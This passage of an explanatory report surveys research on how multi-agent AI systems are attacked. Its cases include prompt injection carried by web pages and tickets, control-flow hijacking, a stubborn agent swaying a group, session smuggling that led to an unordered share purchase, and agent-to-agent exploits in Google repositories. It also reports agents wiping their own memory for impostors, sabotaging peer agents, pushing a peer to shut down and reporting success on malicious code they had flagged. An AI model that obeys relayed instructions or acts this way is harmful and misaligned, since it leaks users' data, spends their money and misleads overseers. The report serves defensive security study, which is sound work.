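The custodian disclosed more than it should have in 41% of conversations where requests sounded urgent or fell outside its usual job, compared with 20% of those involving overt impersonation. The paper suggests that models detect an obvious attack more easily than a request from a colleague with a plausible emergency.

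The paper also tested two remedies. Splitting the sensitive information among several custodians cut Llama-3-8B's over-exposure at high trust from 0.71 to 0.38, and adding a guardian agent to supervise the custodian cut it to 0.36. Both made Llama-3-8B somewhat worse at low trust. For the split, the paper attributes this to the extra messages between custodians, which count as slight exposure under its conservative measure.

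The experiment has less to do with trust between AI agents than its title implies. The published scenarios set the trust level with a sentence in the custodian's role description, saying that it trusts someone very much or not at all. That person is often an employee or client with a human name. In one scenario, the custodian plays a manager whose warehouse is on fire and must decide whether to give an employee the door code so the employee can rescue the gold. Many human managers would give it to an employee they trusted.

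The study shows that a sentence about trust can greatly change what a model discloses. Developers write such sentences whenever they tell an agent about the other agents it works with. The study doesn't show how a model treats another agent when nobody has told it whom to trust. Xu and colleagues also report that trust helped the agents complete their tasks, but the three success rates they give for Llama-3-8B are identical to its over-exposure rates, so these may not be separate measurements.

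### Live agents that misjudged who was speaking

Both of those studies used short exchanges designed in advance. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports on six agents that ran around the clock with email accounts, persistent memory, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, and for two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

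Several of the failures began with a mistake about identity. One researcher adopted the display name of an agent's owner. In a channel where the two had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account number did not match the name and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, with no record of that exchange, it accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest that putting the owner's permanent account number in the agent's standing instructions would partly prevent this.

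Strangers often didn't need to impersonate anyone, because the agents carried out most requests from non-owners as long as the requests didn't look harmful. One agent handed over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the person asking.

Another agent, called Flux, read its earlier messages in a shared channel, mistook them for the work of a second copy of itself, and posted its own source code publicly to compare the two. The confusion lasted about six minutes.

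One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to store a link to a set of rules that the researcher could edit. Ash at first refused about half of the harmful additions to the rules, but eventually complied with each one after the researcher reworded it. Ash sent an agent called Flux emails designed to make Flux shut down, and shared the link with another agent without being asked. Nothing checked who had last edited the rules or whether that person had any authority over Ash.

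The agents' influence on one another sometimes helped. One of the Claude agents, Doug, refused a request to move a file, and the other, Mira, carried it out. When Doug warned that the researcher was probing their systems, Mira said it would stop complying. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this new policy in Mira's memory, so it may not have lasted beyond the conversation.

The same two agents rejected a false claim that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. But they checked the claim by asking the account that was supposedly compromised, then treated their agreement with each other as further evidence.

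According to Shapira and colleagues, these agents lack a "stakeholder model", a consistent picture of whom they serve and what they owe to everyone else. They tend to satisfy whoever spoke last, most urgently or most forcefully. This would explain why both fellow agents and strangers with no special standing can redirect them.

The study is a collection of cases and gives no failure rates. The researchers also gave untrusted people direct access to the agents, against the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran them. Because people started most of the agents' actions, the cases can't show whether an agent is more persuasive than a person.

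### Whether newer models notice a bad colleague

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) measures one part of this problem. In each run, a listener agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it can't observe. Four scripted scouts send the listener reports that partly overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the listener that any source might be unreliable. The overlap makes the liar detectable because its false reports eventually contradict the honest ones.

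Newer models generally did better. Claude Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85% of the time even as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Anthropic tested only its own models, so the result doesn't show how other companies' models compare.

Another of its experiments shows why developers can't just make agents more suspicious, even though distrusting every colleague would work well against the lying scout. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, and each agent also had information that the others lacked. To choose correctly, the group had to believe a lone colleague over the apparent consensus, so agents that distrusted every colleague would do badly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models 17% to 36%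 of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

Agents built on the same model can also be hostile to one another. Anthropic ran three copies of a model on separate virtual machines and didn't tell any of them about the others. Their jobs conflicted because each had to rewrite the same program, on a shared fourth machine, in a different programming language. The copies quickly assumed that someone was sabotaging their work and responded with sabotage of their own, such as shutting down one another's programs and locking one another's accounts. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

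That result is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to trust other agents. The copies were hostile when another agent's work blocked their own task, whereas the agents in the earlier tests were cooperative when the other agent's message seemed to be part of the task. Anthropic found that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but that the models lacked "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting."

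Other recent results concern hostile text in documents and tool results. They vary enormously:

- In the legal tasks of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), indirect injection succeeded 66.2% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 9.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own developer's agent software.
- In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action in only 1% to 3% of chats, compared with about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.
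- Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark for indirect injection.

A model that resists malicious commands in a document may still run them when another agent passes them on. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran none of the six commands that Lupinacci and colleagues hid in documents, but it ran five of them when a peer agent sent them.

### Does it matter that the sender is an AI?

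The most direct recent comparison comes from *PowerBench* (2026), a benchmark of requests that would shift power from some people to others. It includes two versions of each request, one from a human and one from a user who claims to be an AI agent. Models refused the agent more often in all four categories of request. The odds of refusal were between 2.01 and 2.24 times as high for the agent in the three categories that involved a shift of power, and 1.43 times as high in the control category.

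For example, a model that refuses 20% of human requests has refusal odds of 0.25. Doubling those odds to 0.5 raises its refusal rate to about 33%.

This contradicts the idea that models are less cautious with other AI systems, at least for requests of this kind. The situation inside a company is somewhat different, because the agent in *PowerBench* identifies itself as an outsider making a request, whereas an agent on a shared platform usually appears as a colleague doing part of an assigned job.

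Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found some favouritism towards other AIs in a different setting. They asked 12 models with downloadable weights questions that had one correct answer, and showed each model the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label and 17.4% when they were labelled as AI assistants. The rate was 11.8% when the peers were labelled as human, which was not significantly different statistically from the rate with no label.

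Models also favoured their own group when Soffer and colleagues divided the participants arbitrarily into a Blue group and a Green group, so the preference did not depend on being an AI. The models followed their own group 16.4% of the time and the other group only 4.2%. Most of the effects disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. An attacker might still exploit such a preference by claiming to belong to the right group. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents' willingness to adopt a peer's vote depended on the identity on the peer's label, even when the label was false.

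When an agent hears from only one other agent, the label seems to matter less than what the message says. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a receiving agent that had its own evidence along with another agent's draft answer. Across five models and five sets of tasks, the receiver could answer correctly alone in 2,667 cases. After reading the draft, it got 297 of them (11%) wrong. In the worst combination of model and task, the figure was 32%. The researchers examined 82 of these errors, and in 77 the receiver had copied the specific wrong answer in the draft.

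Gong and colleagues then described the same draft as unverified tool output, or removed any mention of its source. Neither change made a significant difference, though the label test was conclusive for only some of the models because a few of the samples were small. The receiver still adopted wrong answers when explicitly told to put its own evidence first. Reversing the draft's conclusion moved the receiver's accuracy in the expected direction in all 11 combinations tested.

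Ignoring other agents would also do harm, since removing a correct draft lowered the receiver's accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, a 2026 study, found that agents acted on requests that invoked someone's authority at similar rates, whoever the sender was.

### Training, role descriptions or missing labels

Researchers offer several explanations for why agents comply with one another, and the experiments test them unevenly.

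One explanation is training. Developers train models to be helpful in conversation, and Xu and colleagues think this makes them inclined to go along with a fellow agent. Lupinacci and colleagues suspect that safety training mostly covers requests from people and doesn't protect against requests from other AI systems. None of these studies compared models that differed only in their training, so the explanation is plausible but untested. *PowerBench* counts against the stronger version, since the models it tested were more guarded with agents. Newer Claude models did better against the lying scout, which suggests that a developer can improve this behaviour, though those models differ from their predecessors in many other ways.

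There is better evidence for the effect of role descriptions. When Xu and colleagues changed the stated level of trust but kept the model and scenario the same, Llama-3-8B's over-exposure rose from 5% to 71%. Role descriptions could also explain part of the peer effect in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, where the receiving agent had been told to expect work from other agents. If so, what looks like trust between agents is partly obedience to the developer who wrote their role descriptions.

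The last explanation is that the model can't tell where a message came from. This is certainly true of many systems, but labelling the source in the text doesn't reliably help. Labels made no significant difference in the handovers that Gong and colleagues tested, but they shifted conformity by several points in Soffer and colleagues' groups and raised refusals in *PowerBench*. So models can react to a label, but they do so whether or not it is accurate. In *Agents of Chaos*, anyone could change the display name that served as a label, and the agent caught the impostor only when it compared the account number, which the impostor couldn't change.

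## Enterprise data: how one compromised agent reaches the rest

Most of those tests stopped after one handover. Company agents often work in longer chains, where the agent that reads an outside document may be three or four steps away from the one that can open the customer database. Each step gives a model a chance to detect a false instruction, but it also removes some of the evidence needed to do so.

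### A ticket that passes through four agents

Suppose a stranger files a support ticket claiming that an outside auditor is entitled to customer records. The company has an orchestrator and separate agents for reading tickets, querying the database and sending email.

| Receiver | What it sees | What it assumes | What is lost by this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket agent | The full ticket and the sender's address | The ticket describes a real need | Nothing yet |
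| Orchestrator | A short summary saying an audit needs customer records | The ticket agent would have mentioned anything odd | The sender's address and exact words |
| Database agent | A task to fetch certain records | The orchestrator has decided that the work is legitimate | Any sign that a ticket started the job |
| Email agent | A finished file and a recipient | Whoever fetched the file had the right to share it | The reason for the request and any limits on the records |

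No model in this chain has to fail badly for the attack to work. A summary is supposed to leave things out, and the sender's address is an obvious thing to drop when the next agent only needs a task. The database agent could even verify that the orchestrator is genuine, that nobody altered the message, and that the orchestrator may ask for customer records. These checks would all pass because the only false statement is the stranger's, which never reaches the database agent.

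Access rights can lose their origin in the same way. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, asks "whose token is it?" when a request reaches the final system. If the database receives the orchestrator's token, nothing in the token identifies the person the work is for. If it receives the token of the employee who opened the ticket queue, the request appears to come from someone who never made it. Trent says the user's identity is lost after two handovers, and the ticket has gone through three by the time the file reaches the email agent.

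### When a web page poses as a status report

Agents also send each other operational messages, such as progress updates and error reports, and an orchestrator uses these to decide which agent to call next. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested whether an outsider could take control of a system through these messages.

The attacker in the study controlled no agent and could not write to the system directly. The attack only required an honest user to have the system open a hostile web page or file. An agent read it and reported back, and the hostile text reached the rest of the system looking like a status report on the task. Nothing checked whether that report came from the system's software or from the page or file. If the attack worked, the system ran a program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer.

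Triedman and colleagues tried this on three open-source toolkits. They ran AutoGen and MetaGPT with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, and CrewAI with only the two OpenAI models. They repeated each variant ten times. For comparison, they also used three injection texts from earlier research and asked the systems directly to do the harmful thing.

| System | Hijacking through a web page | Earlier injection texts | Direct request |
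|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator with a task ledger | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, simpler orchestrator | 64% | Not tested | 1% |
| AutoGen, agents in fixed rotation | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% | 50% |

The first column shows the published averages, which don't all match the detailed results. For example, a simple mean of the four models in fixed rotation is 76.5%. Uneven numbers of trials may explain the difference. The rates also varied widely between models. MetaGPT ran the attacker's program 90% of the time with GPT-4o and 2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

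Systems built on GPT-4o never carried out the harmful action when a user asked for it outright, and they explicitly refused 72% of the time. But they carried it out in 58% to 90% of trials when the request came through a web page. The model's caution depended on recognising a harmful request, and the request no longer looked harmful by the time it reached the agent that ran programs.

In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised that the program was malicious and wrote a warning beside it. It then reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the program. In one AutoGen run, a coding agent refused to write harmful code, so the file-reading agent wrote its own version, which a third agent executed despite a comment saying that nobody should.

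Triedman and colleagues describe the agents as confused deputies, "laundering the adversary's requests so they appear as trusted outputs of trusted agents." They attribute the weakness to how a system decides what to do next. The result for fixed rotation complicates this explanation, because the order of agents in that design is set in advance. The agent that runs programs always gets a turn and can see part of the other agents' messages. A shared history can therefore be enough to spread the instruction, even without an orchestrator to redirect.

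Another test, on CrewAI, bears more directly on company data. The researchers gave the system access to stored information about a user and tried to make it assemble a personal profile and send it out. This worked in 3% to 65% of trials, depending on the models and on whether the hostile text was in a local file or on a web page. For local files, the rate was 51% with GPT-4o as the orchestrator and about 33% with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, averaged over the two models used for the other agents. Triedman and colleagues think a more capable orchestrator is better at completing tasks with several steps, which would include an attacker's.

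All four models date from 2024, and newer ones resist hostile documents much better, so the percentages are a poor guide to a system built today. The accounts of individual runs will likely stay relevant longer. One agent's refusal or warning still protects the system only if the software passes it on and makes it binding.

### Altered messages

In *Agent-in-the-Middle*, a communication attack published in 2025, the attacker intercepts genuine messages on their way to an agent and changes them, so the attacker may not need to mislead any agent into writing a false one. According to *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026), the attack showed that controlling even one channel can steer a group's decision or degrade its reasoning.

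The attacker needs access to the path between two agents, such as a message queue or a shared memory that too many programs can write to. The attack works because the system doesn't check whether messages were altered on the way. In the ticket example, the ticket agent could report that the auditor's claim was unverified, and the attacker could remove that word before the message reached the orchestrator. Testing the ticket agent would show no fault, because it did its job correctly. An investigator would have to compare the message it sent with the one that arrived, which is possible only if the system keeps both.

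### How one stubborn agent moves a group

Some company agents discuss a question over several rounds before they act. Abedini and colleagues, a team based mainly at the German research centre CISPA, studied what happens when one member of such a group keeps insisting on a false answer. They borrowed an equation that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to describe how people revise their opinions in a group:

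b_i(t+1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) α_i b_i(t) + (1 − γ_i)(1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)

The equation gives an agent's next belief as a mixture of its original belief, its current belief and the beliefs of the agents it hears from.

- b_i(t) is agent i's belief in round t. For a single claim, it can be a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).
- s_i is the belief the agent held before the discussion, for instance because of its instructions.
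- γ_i (gamma) is its stubbornness, from 0 to 1, which sets how strongly the original belief keeps pulling it back.
- α_i (alpha), also from 0 to 1, is its resistance to peers. It divides the rest of the weight between the agent's current belief and what the others think.
- w_ij is the weight agent i gives to agent j. The weights an agent gives to its peers add up to 1.

In this example, three agents are deciding whether a customer file has clearance to leave the company, which it does not. Agent A is compromised and always reports a belief of 1, so its stubbornness is 1. Agents B and C are honest and start with a belief of 0. Each has a stubbornness of 0.2 and a resistance of 0.5, and each gives equal weight to the other two agents.

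In the first round, B's new belief is:

0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.2

C moves to 0.2 as well. In the second round, B hears 1 from A and 0.2 from C:

0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.32

After a third round, B and C are at 0.392, and they eventually settle at 0.5 without receiving any new evidence. B moves partly because it treats C's growing doubt as a second opinion, although that doubt came entirely from A. If C had stayed at 0, B would have settled at 0.33.

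With no stubbornness at all, B and C would both end at 1, fully convinced. The outcome also depends on who can talk to whom:

| Position of the compromised agent | Where the honest agents settle |
|---|---|
| At the centre, so B and C hear only A | 0.67 and 0.67 |
| All three agents hear each other | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| At the edge, so only B hears A, and C hears only B | 0.43 for B and 0.29 for C |

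Abedini and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, this order holds for any group of three or more, then tested it with real models. Groups of six agents, built on one of six models, spent ten rounds discussing multiple-choice questions about common sense and about which software tool suits a task. One agent had instructions to keep defending a randomly chosen wrong answer.

The attack success rate measures how often honest agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one, on questions that every honest agent got right when no attacker was present. It was 65% with the attacker at the centre, 33% when every agent heard every other agent, and 24% with the attacker at the edge. This matters for companies because an orchestrator sits at the centre.

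The agents in these tests argued in ordinary language and did not use the equation. The researchers fitted it afterwards to the beliefs the agents reported, and it accounted for between 85% and 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the questions. When they fitted it only to the earlier rounds and used it to predict the last three, it still accounted for 77% to 97%. The fit was worst for the smallest model.

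The equation suggests giving the suspect agent less weight as a defence. If B and C reduced A's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 in the fully connected example, they would settle at 0.17. But this requires knowing which agent to distrust. Abedini and colleagues had a central program score each agent on ten warm-up questions with known answers, then told the other agents to weigh that agent's messages by its score. With GPT-5 mini, this cut the attacker's success rate from 19% to 2%.

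An attacker could exploit the scores by answering the warm-up questions correctly. Its success rate against GPT-OSS-120B rose from 9% without any defence to 95%, because its score gave the other agents an official reason to believe it. When the program kept testing agents at random during the later questions, the rate fell to 15%, still worse than having no scores. For two of the five models, the combined defence did better than no scores even against this attacker.

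A company can easily make the same mistake even if no attacker plans ahead. A ticket agent that has accurately summarised ten thousand tickets has a high score, but the next ticket may be hostile. The agent's record shows that it usually summarises well, but doesn't establish that the person who wrote the ticket has a right to customer data.

The study assumes independent agents that debate, while many company agents pass a task along once and act on it. The size of the effect may differ in those systems, but a central position is probably still a disadvantage because every other agent depends on what the orchestrator passes on.

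### Winning work with a misleading agent card

The agents described so far were already inside the system, but under A2A a company's agent can also seek help from outside agents. It chooses among them by reading the cards they publish about themselves.

An agent's publisher writes its card, and nothing in the card proves that the description of the agent's abilities is accurate. If a language model picks the agent for a task, the card's text is also part of the model's input. An outside agent whose card overstates its abilities could therefore win work that should have gone to a better one. Depending on how the company's software presents the card, its text could also influence the choice as any injected text can.

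Once the outside agent has won the task, it receives whatever data the task contains, such as two customer lists that need to be reconciled. The company's agent sends this data voluntarily, through an approved protocol, so a system that watches for break-ins may detect nothing unusual. The outside agent can then return a false result, which enters the company's own chain as the work of a specialist whose methods the caller can't inspect.

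This requires a client that accepts agents it finds by itself and lets a model choose between them. A company that uses a fixed list of approved partners is much less exposed. The attack also requires that no one checks whether the agent can do what its card claims or whether this particular data may leave the company. A digital signature on the card makes it harder to publish a card in someone else's name, but it doesn't replace either check.

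*Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from May, includes impersonation of this kind as one of three scenarios. A malicious agent poses as a legitimate one over A2A and uses that position to gain influence over tools that the victim reaches through MCP. The second scenario runs from MCP to A2A, and the third runs through context that carries over from one protocol to the other.

### A stranger, two agents and Google's repository

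The most detailed case of one agent recruiting another in 2026 comes from software development. Google keeps the Python version of its Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, in a public repository called adk-python. Anyone can propose a change there, but only trusted maintainers can accept one. *I'll Just Call You* (2026), by Lisichkin of the AI security company Pillar Security, describes how agents made that division less clear.

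The repository used a triage agent that read proposals from the public, labelled them and posted comments. It also used more powerful agents that took instructions through comments, but only from people with trusted status. The triage agent posted from an ordinary user account that also had trusted status.

So a stranger could write a proposal that led the triage agent to post a comment, and the comment could start a more powerful agent. The second agent's software checked which account had posted the comment but not whose words it contained. Because the account was trusted, the software treated the request as a trusted person's decision, even though the stranger's name was still visible on the original proposal.

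Lisichkin tested this on a copy of the set-up in Pillar's lab. The first attempts failed, but the triage model eventually posted the comment, and the second agent started. That agent could run commands on its host machine, and its credential allowed it to edit other people's comments and approve proposed changes. A different researcher had already got the triage agent in the live repository to repeat a harmless marker, which is separate evidence that the first step worked there.

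An attacker still could not merge code, meaning add it to the official version, without a maintainer, but Lisichkin worked out how to deceive one. The attacker could rewrite the discussion around a malicious proposal so that the maintainer saw a complete but false record of a staff member requesting an automated review and the review approving the code.

Google's reward panel declined to pay for the report because the attack depended on deceiving a maintainer into merging the code. Google still strengthened the repository's protections and credited the finding. The attack did need a maintainer's approval, as Google said, but Lisichkin is right that it targeted the information the maintainer relied on.

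Soon after the first discovery, Google added a new pair of agents to the repository. One analysed reports from the public, and the other wrote fixes when a trusted account asked for them. Lisichkin found the same weakness, but the potential harm was greater because the machine running the second agent held credentials for the trusted account and for Google Cloud. In a demonstration, a credential was sent out of the machine. Outsiders can't see which permissions it had, so they don't know how much an attacker could have done with it.

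Pillar calls this the first practical case of agents attacking agents in a real production environment. That is debatable, since Pillar ran the full attack chain on a copy, and AppOmni had made one ServiceNow agent recruit another nine months earlier. OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), an AI incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, records that Google deleted the vulnerable workflows and patched the flaws.

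In a poster for the security conference DEF CON, Lisichkin wrote that the impact had at first "looked almost boring", because an outsider could only make an agent post text. Someone reviewing the triage agent alone might well have looked no further. Its ability to comment became dangerous only because another agent treated some comments as instructions.

### Protocol pivoting and the flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox

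Security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin uses the term "protocol pivoting" for attacks that enter through one agent protocol and use the trust between components to reach something available only through another. The term adapts "pivoting", in which intruders use one hacked computer to reach the next. According to *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026), in the attack chains Mohiuddin describes, a hostile instruction enters one component and then passes to the next as an ordinary work request.

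Mohiuddin's best-documented finding is a flaw in MCP Toolbox, a Google product that connects agents to databases and other sources. Google's official record of the flaw, *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), lists it as CVE-2026-14540 and credits Mohiuddin as the finder. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google rated it 8.0 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in version 1.5.0.

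Server-side request forgery is an old problem in web software. An attacker who can't reach a company's internal systems makes a server that has access send the request instead. The server is a confused deputy, misused for its network access rather than for file access. In MCP Toolbox, the component that fetched web data followed redirects without checking where they led, so an attacker who could influence part of the requested address could send the request to an internal service.

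Google notes that the input could come from an attacker directly or from a "malicious data-driven prompt". In the second case, an agent that reads a hostile document could pass the harmful value to the toolbox in what looks like a normal request for data. But the record describes a fault in a single server. It mentions neither A2A nor a second agent, and the flaw would exist without them. The record confirms a weakness that an attack through several agents could use, but it doesn't show whether anyone could complete such an attack in a real company.

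The same product had another flaw of this type. The flaw could leak a user's access token or, in some configurations, the broader token of a service account, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. A service account belongs to a program rather than a person and often has access to many people's data.

Several other organisations made the same mistake. Mohiuddin told Stanciuc (2026, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*) that Google, the bank JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency DINUM and an Indonesian city have all fixed request-forgery flaws in their MCP servers. Some findings are less serious than the one in MCP Toolbox. Antipov reports that a flaw in an MCP server from the security company Rapid7, which let an attacker insert data into a query, received a severity score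 of only 2.7.

*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, attributes part of the pattern to MCP itself, saying that the protocol defines no binding security requirements. The MCP version released in July, a month after the draft, does include some, but they would not have prevented the redirection problem, because the toolbox was allowed to make web requests and the fault was in how it made them.

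Press reports of these cases can make it hard to tell how far each one went:

| Case | What researchers showed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked control flow | AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT ran an attacker's program in a lab. | Demonstration |
| Stubborn agent in a group | Agents gave up correct answers in a lab. | Demonstration |
| Pivoting between MCP and A2A | A preprint set out three scenarios. | Proposed attack, with no victim named |
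| MCP Toolbox | Released versions followed unsafe redirections. | Patched flaw, with no exploitation reported by the end of July 2026 |
| Google repository | A stranger's text started a powerful agent on a copy. | Fixed weakness, with no malicious use reported |

None of the five is an attack observed in practice. The lack of reports is only weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack would leave records that look like normal work.

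### A new class of attack, or old flaws in a new place?

*Protocol Pivoting* describes protocol pivoting as a new class of attack. It argues that the security models of MCP, A2A and similar protocols each assume the protocol operates alone. A reviewer could therefore find each protocol sound and still miss an attack that crosses between them. Triedman and colleagues also describe control-flow hijacking as a new threat, distinct from indirect prompt injection, and report that earlier injection texts almost never worked in their tests.

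There is a good case against both claims. NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the MCP Toolbox flaw under the standard category for server-side request forgery, and an ordinary software update fixed it. Hijacked control flow begins when a model reads text from a document and follows it, which is the usual definition of indirect prompt injection. The three older texts failed because they were poorly suited to these systems, so their failure is weak evidence about injection in general. Triedman and colleagues themselves call their attack an instance of the confused deputy, a problem Hardy described in 1988.

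In *AI agent security*, the journalist Constantin (2026) reported on four research teams that each broke AI agents in a different way within ten days in July, and traced all four attacks to the same flaw.

Whether a company can break the chain by fixing each component separately is more important than the name. For MCP Toolbox, it largely can. Once the server blocks unsafe redirections, it no longer matters whether the harmful address came from a person, a document or another agent.

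In the Google repository, a reviewer who looked at either agent alone could easily have missed that one could start the other. Lisichkin observes that a public triage agent is reasonable, and so is a review agent reserved for maintainers. The setup also had ordinary mistakes, such as unrestricted tools and an agent with a trusted person's status, and fixing them would have reduced the damage.

The techniques used in pivoting are therefore old, and a company can deal with several of them using existing methods. But more components can now pass on an instruction. Agents forward requests in plain language as part of their normal job, so an attacker can sometimes move from one system to another without exploiting a software flaw. This is a good reason to test whole chains of components, but there is little reason to treat every MCP bug as unprecedented.

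### Records, credentials and a log full of authorised agents

The most direct loss is confidential data. An attacker who reaches the database agent can get anything that agent can read, and the company can't take the records back once they are stolen. An agent can also combine details from several sources, none of them very sensitive alone, into a sensitive file, as the personal profiles assembled by CrewAI agents show.

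Stolen credentials can do more lasting damage because a thief can keep using them without misleading any model, so the credentials on the machine in the Google case mattered more than the comments. A company that discovers such a theft has to replace every credential the compromised agent could reach. If several agents share a credential, replacing it interrupts all of them.

The log is the hardest part to fix because it would show only permitted actions by authorised agents, as in the supplier example. In the ticket example, an investigator tracing the email back would reach the orchestrator and find a normal job. They would find the ticket only if the system had stored the text of each message and linked each message to the one that prompted it.

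In Lisichkin's scenario, the discussion record would also be false, with invented approvals under the names of real staff. A maintainer accused of approving the code without proper review could not use the record as a defence, and the company could not use it to find the attacker. The company would need a separate record that the agents' credentials can't edit.

An investigator who does find the hostile ticket still has to work out where else its content went. The ticket agent may have saved its summary to shared memory, and other agents may have copied it from there into unrelated work. Shutting down the ticket agent would not remove those copies, each of which is now attributed to a trusted internal source.

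## Finance: unauthorised trades, payments and disclosure

A bank or broker has fewer ways to undo what an agent does with money than a company has to undo a change to a customer record, which it can often restore from a backup. Exchanges execute orders in a fraction of a second, and a firm that bought shares by mistake can usually only sell them again at the current price. If it bought 10 shares at $100 each and the price falls to $97 before anyone notices, it loses $30 plus fees. Card networks can reverse many disputed payments, but a completed transfer on a public blockchain is normally final.

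Leaks are also hard to repair. A client's holdings and plans are confidential, and anyone who learns of a large order in advance can trade ahead of it. Financial firms routinely buy research, price data and identity checks from outside companies, which may now supply them through agents. A financial agent can therefore consult an outside company's agent while it has a client's portfolio in its context and a tool for placing orders.

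### A market briefing that led to a share purchase

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack it calls agent session smuggling. One agent asks another to do a task, and the second agent makes its own requests in the same conversation before it delivers the result.

The team built two agents that communicated over A2A. One was a financial assistant that could look up a user's portfolio and buy shares for them. The other was a research assistant, running as a separate remote service, that supplied market news. The attacker controlled the research assistant, and the attack depended on the financial assistant connecting to it.

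In the first demonstration, the user asked to see the portfolio and then for a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant passed the second request to the research assistant, which replied with a series of harmless-looking questions. In answering them, the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its earlier conversation with the user, and the tools it could use. Its log contains 17 entries between the original request and the finished briefing.

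In the second demonstration, the research assistant sent additional requirements for processing the request. The financial assistant took four extra actions and ended up buying 10 shares that the user had not ordered. This version assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, either from public information or from an attack like the first.

The user got the briefing both times. The researchers saw the intermediate messages only because they used a developer's interface that displays every internal step. An ordinary chat interface would probably show just the final answer, so the user might not learn of the purchase until the next account statement.

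The attack works better when the agents remember their conversation, because a hostile agent can base each question on the previous answers. A hostile document gets only one chance to mislead a model, and its text can't adapt to the model's response. Each of the agent's requests may also look like a reasonable part of the same job, since a researcher might need to know what a client owns. Palo Alto Networks considers MCP servers less suited to the attack because they generally handle each call separately and run fixed code.

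As in the ServiceNow test, the system did not check authority. A supplier of market news has no right to order a trade or read a client's conversation, but no software outside the model enforced that limit. Palo Alto Networks recommends, among other measures, that the client's agent compare each incoming message with the original task. This would probably catch a share purchase during a request for news, but it might miss questions about the portfolio because they are close to the topic.

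Palo Alto Networks found no flaw in A2A itself and had not seen the attack used in practice. Its two successful demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but it reports no success rate. The company also recommends several of its own products as protection against such threats. It considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents, although AppOmni's ServiceNow test, published the following month, succeeded under that condition.

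### What AP2 signs

A share purchase made in a chat leaves little evidence of who wanted it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to provide that evidence for shopping. Louck, Dvir and Stulman argued in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) that a general protocol such as A2A is not enough for high-stakes payments, and cited Google's decision to create AP2 as support.

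AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed authorisations. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate proves to the merchant that the shopping agent may buy a particular set of items, and a Payment Mandate proves to the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for them. The merchant signs the checkout, and each mandate includes a hash of the checkout, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits the checkout's contents.

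If the user is present, they see and approve the finished checkout on a screen controlled by ordinary software. If the user will be absent, they approve limits in advance, and the agent signs the finished purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies then use ordinary code to check the purchase against those limits.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol therefore focuses on limiting the loss if a shopping agent is manipulated.

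| Question | What AP2 does |
|---|---|
| Did anyone change the merchant's offer after signing? | The signature and hash reveal any change. |
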